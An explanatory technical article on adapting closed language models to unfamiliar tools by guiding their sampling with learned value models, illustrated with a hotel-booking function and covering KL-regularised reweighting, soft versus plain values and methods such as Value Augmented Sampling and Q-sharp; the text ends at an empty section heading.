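# Adapting closed language models to new tools by guiding their sampling

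## What a developer can and cannot do with a closed model

A closed language model is one that outsiders can use only through its provider's interface. They send text and get text back, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay on the provider's servers. Sampling-time guidance adapts such a model without changing its weights. The model generates candidate words, steps or whole answers, and a separate program, usually a small neural network that the developer has trained, scores them and keeps the good ones. Developers can use this method to get a closed model to operate software that rarely appeared in its training data.

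For example, a hotel company might connect a closed model to its own booking software so that guests can book rooms by typing requests in plain English. The software's `create_booking` function expects a bed type, an arrival date and a number of nights, but the model may repeatedly get the call wrong. It may call `reserve_room`, which does not exist, or put the departure date where the number of nights belongs. It may also wrap a correct call in two sentences of explanation that the software cannot parse.

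Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, sorted failures in much the same way, into wrong functions, wrong arguments and text that will not run. In their example, a robot has one function for moving to a position and another for raising its arm, and the task is to move to (20, 30). A model may raise the arm by 20, move to (30, 20), or write a short tutorial on creating a robot object. Swapping the coordinates is the most troublesome error because the call runs without an error message and the robot ends up in the wrong place.

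If the hotel company had the model's weights, it could collect some correct calls to create_booking and train the model on them. Nobody has done this for create_booking, but providers do it for their own favourite tools. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* explains that the company optimised its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with its published tools, such as those for shell commands and text editing, so Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

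### Tokens, sampling and tool calls

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The division is finicky: OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, warns developers that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits. At each step the network takes the prompt plus everything it has written so far and computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold around 100,000 of them. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

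π0(y) = exp(logit of y) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

π0 is the next-token distribution of the base model, the frozen model that a developer wants to guide. Suppose a guest has asked for twin beds and the next token in the call should give the bed type. Only three tokens have any real chance: "double" with a logit of 2, "twin" with 1 and "suite" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The log-probabilities (natural logarithms) are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, so they differ by the same amounts as the logits.

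The provider's software then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software never revises an earlier token, so if it draws "double", all later text continues from that word.

A tool call is text generated by this same loop. In the exchange that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the developer's application first sends the model a request with a list of available tools. The model returns a call, which names a function and gives its arguments in a fixed format. The application runs the matching code and sends the result back in a second request. The model then answers the user or makes further calls. OpenAI inserts the tool list as text into the system message (the standing instructions ahead of the conversation) and bills it as input.

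The model has no direct access to the booking software. It receives only the developer's description and the results that come back, so it has no information about a rule that exists only in the hotel's code, such as a two-night minimum in August, until a booking fails. The developer can also intervene before any code runs, because the model's text goes first to the company's own program, which can reject a call, ask for another, or choose among several.

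### Reward, best-of-N and KL divergence

To choose among several calls, a developer needs a way to rank them. They can use a reward, which is a number that scores a finished output. In the hotel example, the reward could be 1 if the right booking appears in the database and 0 if it does not. Rewards can also come from a formula, such as a word count, or from a neural network trained to imitate human judgements.

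The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N, which means generating N complete outputs for the same request, scoring each and keeping the one with the highest score. If the model gets a booking right one time in five and the attempts are independent, eight attempts will include at least one correct call about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and reliable scoring will select a correct one. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a single request can ask for up to 128 answers, and the developer pays for the tokens in all of them.

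Besides the cost, a second drawback is that the reward for a booking is available only after the booking is made. This matters more for tools than for essays. A company that tests eight candidate calls on its live system will make several bookings, so it needs a test copy of the software or a program that predicts success from the text of the call. The reward also scores only finished outputs, so a developer who wants to steer individual tokens needs a value model, which predicts the reward from a partly written call.

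Maximizing reward alone can also ruin a model's output. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as maximizing average reward while staying within a fixed distance of the base model, because the base model's distribution carries its general abilities, including reasoning. The limit also matters when the scorer is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, since optimizing hard for its score tends to produce bad outputs that score well.

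The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it). For a guided distribution q and the base distribution π0 it is

KL(q ‖ π0) = sum over tokens of q(y) · log( q(y) / π0(y) )

The divergence measures how much likelier tokens drawn from the guided distribution are there than under the base model, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the hotel example, raising the logit of "twin" from 1 to 3 changes the probabilities of "double", "twin" and "suite" to roughly 26%, 71% and 3.5%, and the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.47. The divergence for a whole output is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over outputs from the guided model, so many small changes can move a long answer as far from the base model as one large change.

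### What the interface returns and accepts

How much a developer can guide a closed model's sampling depends on what the interface accepts and returns. Researchers usually describe these levels of access as boxes. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) defines a black box as one where the user sees only the output for a given input, and a grey box may also return the output's probability. *BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang et al., 2024) adds the white box, where the user also has the parameters. The grey-box category is too coarse for guidance because it includes interfaces that permit quite different methods.

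If a closed model returns only text, the developer can see finished answers and score them. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities for a few tokens per position, up to the 20 most likely according to OpenAI's reference page. With these, the developer can rescore the leading candidates but learns little about the rest of the vocabulary. The method in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs the probability of every possible next token, because it multiplies the closed model's whole distribution by that of a second, smaller language model. The paper is partly a plea to providers to release these probabilities.

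*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) distinguishes read access to the distribution, which covers everything described above, from write access, which an interface grants when it accepts a bias on tokens. The developer names a token and a number, and the provider adds the number to that token's logit before sampling. Adding b multiplies the token's odds by e to the power b, so a bias of 2 on "twin" produces exactly the shift in the hotel example, and a bias of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150. OpenAI's scale runs from −100, which effectively bans the token, to 100, which nearly guarantees it.

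Prefill lets the developer write the opening of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Token-by-token guidance relies heavily on this. If the guide prefers "twin" where the model would have sampled "double", the model has to continue as though it had generated "twin" itself. Without prefill, the developer can paste the partial answer into the prompt and ask for a continuation, but the model's next-token probabilities may shift because it is responding to a different text.

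By definition, a developer has no access to a closed model's hidden states or weights. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far, one step before the logits.

| Family of methods | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Text only |
| Best-of-N, or scoring whole calls with a separate model | Text only |
| Scoring an answer step by step | Text, plus prefill or a prompt that carries the partial answer |
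| Guiding each token among the top-k candidates (the k likeliest) | Log-probabilities of the top few tokens, plus a way to continue from the chosen one |
| One fixed bias for every position | Token bias to apply it; log-probabilities of the sampled tokens to learn it |
| Reweighting with a second language model | Full next-token probabilities |
| Grammar constraints | A switch that the provider offers, or control of the sampling itself |
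| Provider-run fine-tuning | A training service |
| Fine-tuning on one's own machines | Weights |
| New tool tokens (ToolkenGPT) | Hidden states and the output layer |

These levels describe an interface on a given date, and the literature becomes confusing when it treats them as properties of a model. Sun and colleagues wrote that GPT-3.5 gave users no output probabilities, but in the same year Han and colleagues obtained the top five probabilities from GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface. Presumably the interface changed between the two projects. Access still differs between providers, and providers still change their terms.

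### Methods that are easy to mistake for guidance

*Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), sorts methods by whether they change the model at the centre of a system or the parts around it. Guided sampling leaves the model unchanged, as do several other methods, but some methods described as leaving it unchanged still require access to its internals.

Prompting changes the model's input. The hotel can rewrite its description of create_booking or add an in-context example, which is a worked request with the correct call beside it (a prompt with one such example is called one-shot, and a prompt with none is called zero-shot). This takes little effort and is sensible to try first, though OpenAI cautions that examples can hurt its reasoning models. Guidance acts on the model's output, so a developer can use both. A prompt can state a condition, such as "for stays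 in August, ask for two nights or more". The single fixed bias that Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) use in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* takes up no room in the prompt, but they concede that it cannot express such conditions. Developers who see only text can also use best-of-N or a small scoring model like the one Sun and colleagues train, so they have more options than Hiranandani and colleagues suggest when they describe such developers as having little besides prompting.

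A developer can change the weights indirectly by fine-tuning through the provider. The developer uploads examples, and the provider trains a customised copy that is also available only through the interface. Sun and colleagues object that customers cannot see which layers the provider trains or how, that they must send sensitive records to the provider, and that training costs far more than ordinary use. OpenAI is also phasing out this option. It closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

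Grammar constraints work most like guidance, because they also act after the model computes its token probabilities and before a token is drawn. The developer supplies a formal description of valid output. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string, and the sampler ignores the others. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls uses a similar approach to guarantee that a call matches the function's declared format. In the hotel example, it would prevent malformed arguments, and listing the permitted bed types in the declaration would prevent invented ones. It makes sense for developers with these problems to switch on strict mode before training anything.

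But the grammar allows "double", "twin" and "suite" because all three are valid bed types, so "twin" keeps its 24% probability. It would also allow the robot's swapped coordinates. A grammar contains rules for what a well-formed call looks like, which somebody can write in advance. Guidance uses a measure of whether calls succeed, which the developer usually has to learn from attempts. The developer can easily use both together.

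ToolkenGPT is the case most likely to mislead, because its description sounds so much like guidance: a frozen model, a small trained add-on, new tools at will. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, give each tool a token of its own, a "toolken", and train for it an embedding, a list of numbers of the same length as the hidden state. An ordinary token's logit is the product of the hidden state h with that token's row in the model's output matrix. ToolkenGPT adds the tool embeddings as extra rows:

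P(next token) = softmax( [W_words ; W_tools] · h )

When the model samples a toolken, the system pauses, shows the model a few demonstrations of that tool, has it fill in the arguments, runs the call and puts the result back into the text. Training adjusts only W_tools and sends no gradients (the correction signals that training uses) through the body of the network, so the original weights stay frozen. But every step needs h, and the extra rows have to compete with the ordinary ones inside the same softmax. Returned text provides neither h nor access to the softmax, so the hotel, which has only an interface, cannot use the method. It suits a company that runs an open model on its own machines and wants to add tools with little training.

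## The model's own distribution, reweighted by reward

To guide a closed model's sampling, a developer first has to choose a new distribution over outputs. It should make successful outputs more likely and otherwise stay as close as possible to the model's own distribution. Once the developer decides how to weigh these two aims against each other, exactly one distribution is best, and the developer can sample from it one token at a time.

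### The objective and its solution

Let x be the prompt and y a complete output. The base model gives y a probability p0(y|x), the product of the next-token probabilities π0 at each position. For a guided distribution q, the objective is

maximise (average reward under q) − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p0)

The KL term penalizes moving away from the base model, and the guidance strength β sets the size of the penalty. When β is near 0, the penalty is so large that q stays at p0. As β grows, the reward counts for more. Han and colleagues cap the divergence instead of penalizing it, but each cap corresponds to some value of β. AI companies often pursue the same objective when they fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to rewards. Several of the papers below use β, η or τ for what is written as 1/β here.

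The best distribution is the base model's own, with each output reweighted by its exponentiated reward:

p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(β · r) over the base model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result in a few lines. Substituting the formula for p* into the divergence between q and p* gives

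KL(q ‖ p*) = KL(q ‖ p0) − β · (average reward under q) + log Z(x)

The objective therefore equals (1/β) · [log Z(x) − KL(q ‖ p*)]. Since Z(x) does not depend on q, maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence, which is zero only when q = p*.

In the hotel example, suppose the rest of the call is always correct, so that the reward is 1 after "twin" and 0 after "double" or "suite". At β = 2, the formula has the same effect as the earlier bias of 2, which raised the probability of "twin" to 71%. The average reward is therefore 0.71 and the penalty, half the divergence, is about 0.24, so the objective is 0.47. Leaving the model unchanged gives an objective of 0.24. Forcing "twin" every time raises the average reward to 1, but the divergence is then 1.41, so the objective is only 0.30.

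### From whole outputs to single tokens

To guide sampling, p* needs a next-token form. Cohen and colleagues derive one by adding up p* over all the outputs that share an opening. Call the text so far the prefix, and let Z(prefix, token) be the average of exp(β · r) over the completions that the base model would write after that token. Then

π*(token | prefix) = π0(token | prefix) · Z(prefix, token) / Z(prefix)

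The denominator is the average of Z(prefix, token) over next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales the probabilities. To choose the next token, the developer multiplies the model's probability for each candidate by that candidate's Z, rescales the products to sum to one, and samples a token from the resulting distribution.

This is exact, because multiplying the formula along a whole output gives the formula for p* again. The numerator at each position is the denominator at the next, so nearly all the Zs cancel, leaving exp(β · r) from the end of the output and Z(x) from the beginning.

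The correction adds log Z to each token's logit. Log Z divided by β is the soft value, which has the same scale as the reward. *Q♯* (pronounced "Q-sharp"; Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft value" in this sense, while Cohen and colleagues use it for Z itself. The correction depends on the prompt and on everything written so far, so one fixed bias can only approximate it.

### Why the weights are unnecessary

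The formula uses the base model's next-token probabilities and an average over its completions. An interface that returns log-probabilities and continues from a chosen prefix supplies both, so gradients and hidden states aren't needed. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) build their theory in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* on just this access. They draw next tokens from the base model, read their probabilities and look up a value for each partial output.

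A developer can also sample from p* without computing Z for partial outputs, by drawing complete outputs and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(β · r). This requires only text from the model, but it can be very slow. Suppose a call has 30 tokens, and at every position half of the base model's probability is on tokens that ruin the call. Then only about one in a billion (2³⁰) complete outputs succeeds. With exact values for partial outputs, the developer can reject a bad token as soon as it appears, and needs only about 60 token draws in all. Rohatgi and colleagues prove more generally that this gap can grow exponentially with the length of the output.

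Estimating Z directly requires finishing the output many times from each candidate token. With five candidates per position and 20 completions for each, a single 30-token tool call would take 3,000 completions. Developers therefore train a value model to predict Z, but its predictions contain errors.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that modest errors in the estimate can do a lot of damage. In one of their examples, the estimate is never off by more than a factor of two, but it scores every candidate token by the value of the text before it. All candidates then get the same score, so the guided model samples exactly as the base model would. In another, the estimate slightly favours one of two equally good tokens, and the distance from the correct distribution grows with the square root of the output's length until it is nearly as large as it can be. No output fails as a result, since both tokens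 are harmless. Tool calls are short, which limits this kind of drift.

### The dispute over which value to use

Value Augmented Sampling, the method of Han and colleagues, multiplies a token's probability by exp(β · V) instead of using Z. Here V is the plain value, the average reward of the base model's completions after that token. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method that uses the same factor, in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*.

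The soft and plain values differ in whether one averages the rewards before or after exponentiating them. If every completion after a token earns the same reward, the two values are equal. If the rewards vary, the average of the exponentials is larger than the exponential of the average, so the soft value is higher. For small β the gap is about β/2 times the variance of the reward; *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) works out the expansion. For large β the soft value approaches the best reward of any completion.

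Zhou and colleagues show with a small example that this can matter a great deal. The model first chooses between a left and a right branch. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model finds a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets nothing, so the plain value is 0.05. Guidance by plain value therefore favours the left branch, and increasingly so as the guidance gets stronger. Z is exp(0.1β) for the left branch and 0.05 · exp(β) + 0.95 for the right, which soon becomes far larger as β grows.

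The table shows this for a base model that picks each branch half the time and gets an average reward of 0.075. The two methods behave identically within the right branch, because one choice remains and the reward after it is certain.

| β | Plain value: goes right | Plain value: average reward | Soft value: goes right | Soft value: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.11 | 50% | 0.11 |
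| 5 | 44% | 0.44 | 84% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.44 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.11 | 100% | 1.00 |

If a developer using the plain value keeps increasing the guidance, most of the gains are eventually lost. Zhou and colleagues add that the plain value can also take the model further from its base distribution than the soft value does, if the base model rarely goes left. But their figure for the soft value's divergence counts only the choice of branch. Picking out the 1-in-20 path on the right adds log 20, or about 3, to that divergence, so the claim holds only if the base model is less than a twentieth as likely to go left as right.

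Han and colleagues' formula uses the plain value because of a simplification in the appendix where they derive it. They first write the guided model's gain in reward as a sum of gains at each token, correctly measured with the base model's plain values. They then simplify with the words "if we consider only the decision at a specific timestep", differentiate with respect to the token probabilities at that position, and keep only that position's terms. This leaves out the effect of the token choice on later prefixes, which have their own gains and KL penalties. The resulting formula is correct when the guide picks one token and the base model writes the rest, but in actual use the guide picks the later tokens too.

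Mudgal and colleagues' approach is more defensible because they state openly that they are solving a narrower problem. Their objective weighs a single token's expected gain against the KL divergence of that choice, and they prove that the plain value solves it. They note that this formulation is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" that companies use in fine-tuning. However, they judge their results by the reward and divergence of whole outputs, and the soft value is optimal for that trade-off.

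Zhang draws the same distinction in writing about training agents. Applied at every token, plain-value guidance gives each output the correct factor exp(β · r) but divides it by the product of the rescaling factors along its path. That product differs between outputs, whereas the correct formula divides them all by the same Z(x). A rescaling factor is large at forks where the choice of next token strongly affects the expected reward, so plain-value guidance underweights outputs that pass through them. The right branch of the example contains such a fork, and at β = 5 its outputs lose a factor of about 6.5. Yet these forks are where a guide can help most. Zhou and colleagues are right under the objective as Han and colleagues state it.

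### How much the difference matters in tests

Zhou and colleagues tested their method, Q♯, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on a sample of 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. The base models were two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model served as the guide, with β set to 10. The Controlled Decoding baseline used the plain value. Accuracy is for one answer per problem.

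| Base model and test | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯'s accuracy lead over Controlled Decoding is small, 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 2.2 on MATH, where one point is five problems. Some of that lead may also come from training. Q♯ collects a second round of data from the guided model and uses a loss suited to right-or-wrong answers, and each choice added about one or two points in the researchers' ablations. The difference in divergence is more convincing, since Q♯ moved the model only a third to a half as far as Controlled Decoding did. Q♯ was also easier to tune. As the researchers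 raised β, Controlled Decoding's divergence rose sharply and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model.

A small guide can help a much larger model, though not always by much. On MATH, a 1-billion-parameter guide raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. The smaller guide raised Llama 3 70B from 45.6% to 46.4%, a difference of four problems in 500. When the researchers took the most common of eight answers instead, its score fell from 55.6% to 55.5% with guidance.

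In one test, the choice of value made almost no difference. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from the centre. The base model had learned to pick an arm at random and follow it to the end. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding both brought it close to perfect accuracy, while several methods that retrain the weights failed. The two methods performed alike because the model's success is practically settled once it has picked an arm, so the reward hardly varies and the two values coincide.

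### Pass-or-fail rewards

With the 0-or-1 reward usual for tools, the plain value of a token is simply p, the base model's chance of success after it, and Z depends on p alone:

Z = (1 − p) + p · exp(β)

Both values rise with p, so they rank tokens identically. A developer who always takes the candidate with the highest value, ignoring the base model's probabilities, will pick the same token either way. The dispute is about how heavily to weigh a difference in p against the base model's preference. It is easy to settle, because one line of arithmetic can convert the output of a network that predicts the chance of success into either value at any β.

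Suppose the hotel's model is about to write the arguments of `create_booking`, which the software accepts in any order. Token A begins the argument for the number of nights. The base model gives it a probability of 0.9, but then usually writes the departure date where the number belongs, so only 20% of these calls succeed. Token B, which begins the argument for the arrival date, has a probability of 0.1, and 80% of the calls that start with it succeed.

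At β = 5, the plain value multiplies A's weight by e¹ and B's by e⁴. B's weight rises about 20-fold relative to A's, and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.69. With the soft value, Z is about 30.5 after A and 118.9 after B, a ratio of only 3.9, so B's probability rises to only 0.30. The gap widens as guidance gets stronger, with B's probability tending to 1 under the plain value and 0.31 under the soft value.

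The figure of 0.31 is the share of the base model's successful calls that start with B. Of 100 calls by the base model, 90 start with A and 18 of those succeed, while 10 start with B and 8 of those succeed, so 8 of the 26 successful calls start with B. At the limit, the soft value therefore gives the base model conditioned on success, which is the distribution the hotel would get by drawing whole calls and discarding every failure. Dymetman proves that this holds for any pass-or-fail reward. A model that writes the same correct call every time also earns a perfect score, but the conditioned distribution is the closest to the base model among all those that never fail. The plain value's limit would exclude the 18 successful calls that start with A.

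Starting most calls with A does little harm if the guide stays on, because it can steer the next token away from the departure date. The 20% success rate applies only when the base model finishes the call alone. According to Zhang, exact reweighting multiplies the odds of success by exp(β), which is about 148 at β = 5. After A, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 37, a success rate of 97%. After B, the rate is 99.8%. Switching from A to B therefore gains less than 3 percentage points with later guidance, compared with 60 without it.

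If the rest of the call is sampled with exact guidance in both cases, weighting by the soft value scores higher on the objective, at 0.73 compared with 0.67 for the plain value. The soft value gives an overall success rate of 98.1% with a divergence of 1.23, while the plain value gives 99.1% with a divergence of 1.60. At this β, the extra divergence lowers the objective by more than the one additional success in 100 raises it.

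If the guide switches off after this token, the plain weighting does better instead. It leads to success 61% of the time, compared with 38% for the soft weighting, and also scores better on the objective. A real guide falls between these cases because it makes mistakes and usually scores only a handful of candidates. If it often fails to steer a call that started with A to success, the developer may do better by giving B more weight than the soft value does.

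Dymetman suggests setting β by choosing a target success rate and solving the odds rule for the β that produces it. If the base model succeeds 20% of the time and the hotel wants 95%, the odds have to rise from 0.25 to 19, a factor of 76, so β should be log 76, about 4.3. With an imperfect guide, the actual success rate will be lower, so the developer still has to measure it.

### When the tool's response is partly chance

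All of this assumes that the text of an output determines its reward, which may not hold when the model uses tools. A correct booking request may fail because the server timed out or another guest had just taken the last room.

Zhang gives a minimal counterexample. The model has only one possible action, and a fair coin then decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. No guidance can change the outcome, so the action is worth 0.5, but at β = 5 the formula for the soft value gives 0.86. The formula is too high because it handles the coin flip as if it depended on tokens still to come, which the model could steer towards a reward of 1.

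The plain average is correct for this kind of chance. Suppose one call will succeed 50% of the time and another 60%, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the server. At β = 5, the better call should gain a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, over the other, but the ratio of the two Zs is only 1.20. In a task with several calls, the developer needs the plain average over the tool's possible replies and the exponentiated average over the tokens the model has yet to write. A test copy of the booking software that always gives the same reply to the same sequence of calls avoids this complication during training, though the live system may still behave differently.

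## Guiding each token with a learned value model

The value models that guide a closed model token by token grew out of earlier work on controlling the tone or topic of generated text.

### From classifiers to value models

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model as a classifier. The model is trained on texts labelled, for example, toxic or harmless, so that it can predict the next token under either label. A token that is much more likely under "harmless" than under "toxic" raises the chance that the text is harmless, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes only two passes through the network, one per label. GeDi then multiplies the base model's probabilities by these scores, raised to a power that sets the strength of the guidance. A guide with 345 million parameters cut the toxicity of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5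 billion, from 1.45 to 1.17 or less on a scale from 1 to 3. Generation slowed from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a network to predict directly whether the finished text would have a given property. Every prefix of a training text becomes an example, and its label is whether the complete text had the property. During generation, they multiply the probabilities of the base model's 200 likeliest tokens by the network's predictions. In one test the model had to complete a rhyming couplet in iambic pentameter. GPT-2 Medium never managed it, a fine-tuned copy succeeded 21% of the time, and the guided model succeeded 44% of the time. (The automatic checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines.)

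If the property is "this call succeeds", FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by p, the chance of success. The soft value does the same when guidance is very strong, so an accurate FUDGE predictor would give token B the same 31% as in the earlier booking example. But FUDGE handles only yes-or-no properties, and Yang and Klein chose not to vary the strength of the guidance.

Reward-guided decoding reuses the reward models that many developers already had. These models learn from pairs of finished answers to predict which one people prefer. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applied such a model to unfinished text. For each of the base model's 10 most likely next tokens, it added a multiple of the reward model's score to the base model's score. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the base, this raised the average reward on chat prompts by about 20% compared with always choosing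 the most likely token. However, *ARGS* used the same reward model to guide the decoding and to grade the results, and the average reward fell again when the reward model's score was given too much weight.

The shortcut is unreliable because training on finished answers doesn't determine the scores of unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still give arbitrary scores to prefixes. In the paper's example, the score is zero until the last token, so the guide has no effect before then. A reward model for hotel bookings could similarly give `create_booking(bed_type="twin"` a low score because the dates and closing bracket are missing, even though the call is correct so far.

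Rashid and colleagues address this by also training on prefixes, giving each prefix the same label as its full answer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion. This works poorly for pass-or-fail tools, because any call that could still be completed correctly gets a perfect score, whether the base model would complete it correctly 80% of the time or 20%.

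Value-guided sampling trains the network to predict the average reward of the base model's completions, which is well defined for every prefix. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. On a test of helpfulness, ARGS lowered the average score from 1.81 to −9.57, while a value model raised it to 3.13. On harmful prompts, where a high score means a safe answer, ARGS raised the score from −6.47 to −3.51, and the value model raised it to 12.99. The comparison somewhat favours the value model, because it learned from the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS used one with 1.7 billion parameters.

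### Value Augmented Sampling, step by step

Han and colleagues' algorithm has a training phase (steps 1 to 3) and a generation phase (steps 4 and 5):

1. Sample answers to a set of prompts from the frozen base model.
2. Score each finished answer with the reward.
3. Train a separate network to predict the reward from every prefix of every answer.
4. For each new token, take the base model's top-k candidates, append each one to the text so far, and run the value model on the k extended texts.
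5. Multiply each candidate's probability by exp(β · V), where V is its predicted value. Multiply the probability of every other token by exp(β · V̄), where V̄ is the average of the k predictions. Rescale, draw a token, append it and return to step 4.

The first three steps require only text from the base model, so a developer can train the guide without log-probabilities, but step 5 requires them. Step 5 also uses the plain value, which Zhou and colleagues showed is not optimal for whole outputs.

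Giving the other tokens the average value avoids favouring or penalizing them. Without this step, their factor would be 1 whatever the scale of the rewards, so if all rewards were negative, the guide would favour every token it had not scored. When Han and colleagues removed the step, results on a summarization task dropped considerably.

The value model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training targets come from TD(λ), or temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The simplest target for a prefix would be the final reward of the answer it came from, which is correct on average but noisy. For example, if the hotel's model writes "twin" correctly but then gets the date wrong, every prefix of that call gets a target of 0, including the ones before the mistake.

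The opposite approach is to use the network's own prediction for the text one token later. This target is less noisy, but early in training the predictions are wrong, and information about the reward spreads backwards through the text only slowly. TD(λ) mixes the two:

target(t) = (1 − λ) · V(t + 1) + λ · target(t + 1)

Here t is the number of tokens written so far. For the finished answer, V and the target both equal the reward. With λ = 1, the target for every prefix is the final reward, and with λ = 0, it is the prediction for the prefix one token longer. Han and colleagues used λ = 0.95 in their tests on open models. For a prefix with 30 tokens still to come, the final reward then makes up 23% of the target (0.95²⁹), and predictions for later prefixes make up the rest. Setting λ to 0 made the results slightly worse.

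Mudgal and colleagues tried both kinds of target in Controlled Decoding. One version trains on final rewards, and they prove that this trains the network toward the correct value as long as the base model wrote the training text. The other trains on the average of the network's own predictions over all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In a test that rewarded answer length, the second version's predictions were much less noisy. But it needs the full next-token distribution during training, which closed models rarely provide.

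Hu and colleagues deal with the noise by requiring only that the predictions along an answer average out to its reward. This raised the two Qwen3 scores further, to 5.53 for helpfulness and 16.25 for safety. However, the predictions no longer have to fit the definition of value. A network could meet the requirement by predicting zero everywhere except at the last token, much like the useless reward model in Rashid and colleagues' example. Hu and colleagues' networks did not do this, since their scores dropped on passages that the researchers had deliberately damaged, but the training objective allows it.

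### Why the value model reads the extended text

Running the value model k times per token seems wasteful, since a network could instead process the text so far once and output a value for every entry in the vocabulary. Reinforcement-learning researchers call these values Q-values.

Han and colleagues tried this with Llama 2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 entries, and got worse results. Most tokens are rare, so training hardly adjusts their part of the output layer, and their values can be almost arbitrary. Considering only the base model's most likely tokens helped a lot, as did a design that gives rare tokens the value of the text before them. Neither performed as well as the network that reads the extended text, which has a single output, so every training example improves it.

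This design should also let the guide use a different tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) from the base model. Han and colleagues don't make this argument, so this is an inference from how the method works. The developer can convert each candidate token back into characters, append it to the text and split the result with the guide's own tokeniser. GeDi and Q-values don't allow this because they produce one score per vocabulary entry, so the guide's vocabulary has to match the base model's. Yang and Klein also required a shared tokeniser for FUDGE, but its predictor reads the extended text too, so the same conversion should work.

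Han and colleagues' experiments support the inference, since they guided Llama 2 with a model from the Pythia family, which splits text differently. The conversion may still reduce accuracy somewhat, because when a candidate token ends in the middle of a word, the guide's tokeniser may produce a fragment that was rare in the guide's training data.

### One token of a booking

Suppose a guest wants twin beds from 14 to 17 August, and the hotel's model has written:

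`create_booking(bed_type="twin", arrival="2027-08-14", nights=`

The correct next token is `3`, but this model tends to write the departure date here, starting with a quotation mark. With k = 5 and β = 5, the step might look like this. The base probabilities and values are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Next token | Base probability | Predicted value | Factor exp(5V) | Guided probability |
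|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 55% | 0.10 | 1.6 | 3.8% |
| `3` | 25% | 0.90 | 90.0 | 94.8% |
| `17` | 8% | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.4% |
| `2` | 5% | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.3% |
| `4` | 3% | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.2% |
| All others | 4% | 0.23 (average) | 3.2 | 0.5% |

The value of `3` is below 1 because the base model could still get the call wrong, for instance by continuing to `30`. The unscored tokens get a larger factor than `17`, which the value model scored low. Their combined probability still falls, because `3` gains much more. If the draw gives `3`, the developer appends it to the call and requests the base model's next five candidates.

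The guide can help here only because `3` was among the base model's top five tokens. If `3` had ranked sixth, it would have received the same average value as thousands of irrelevant tokens.

### What guidance costs

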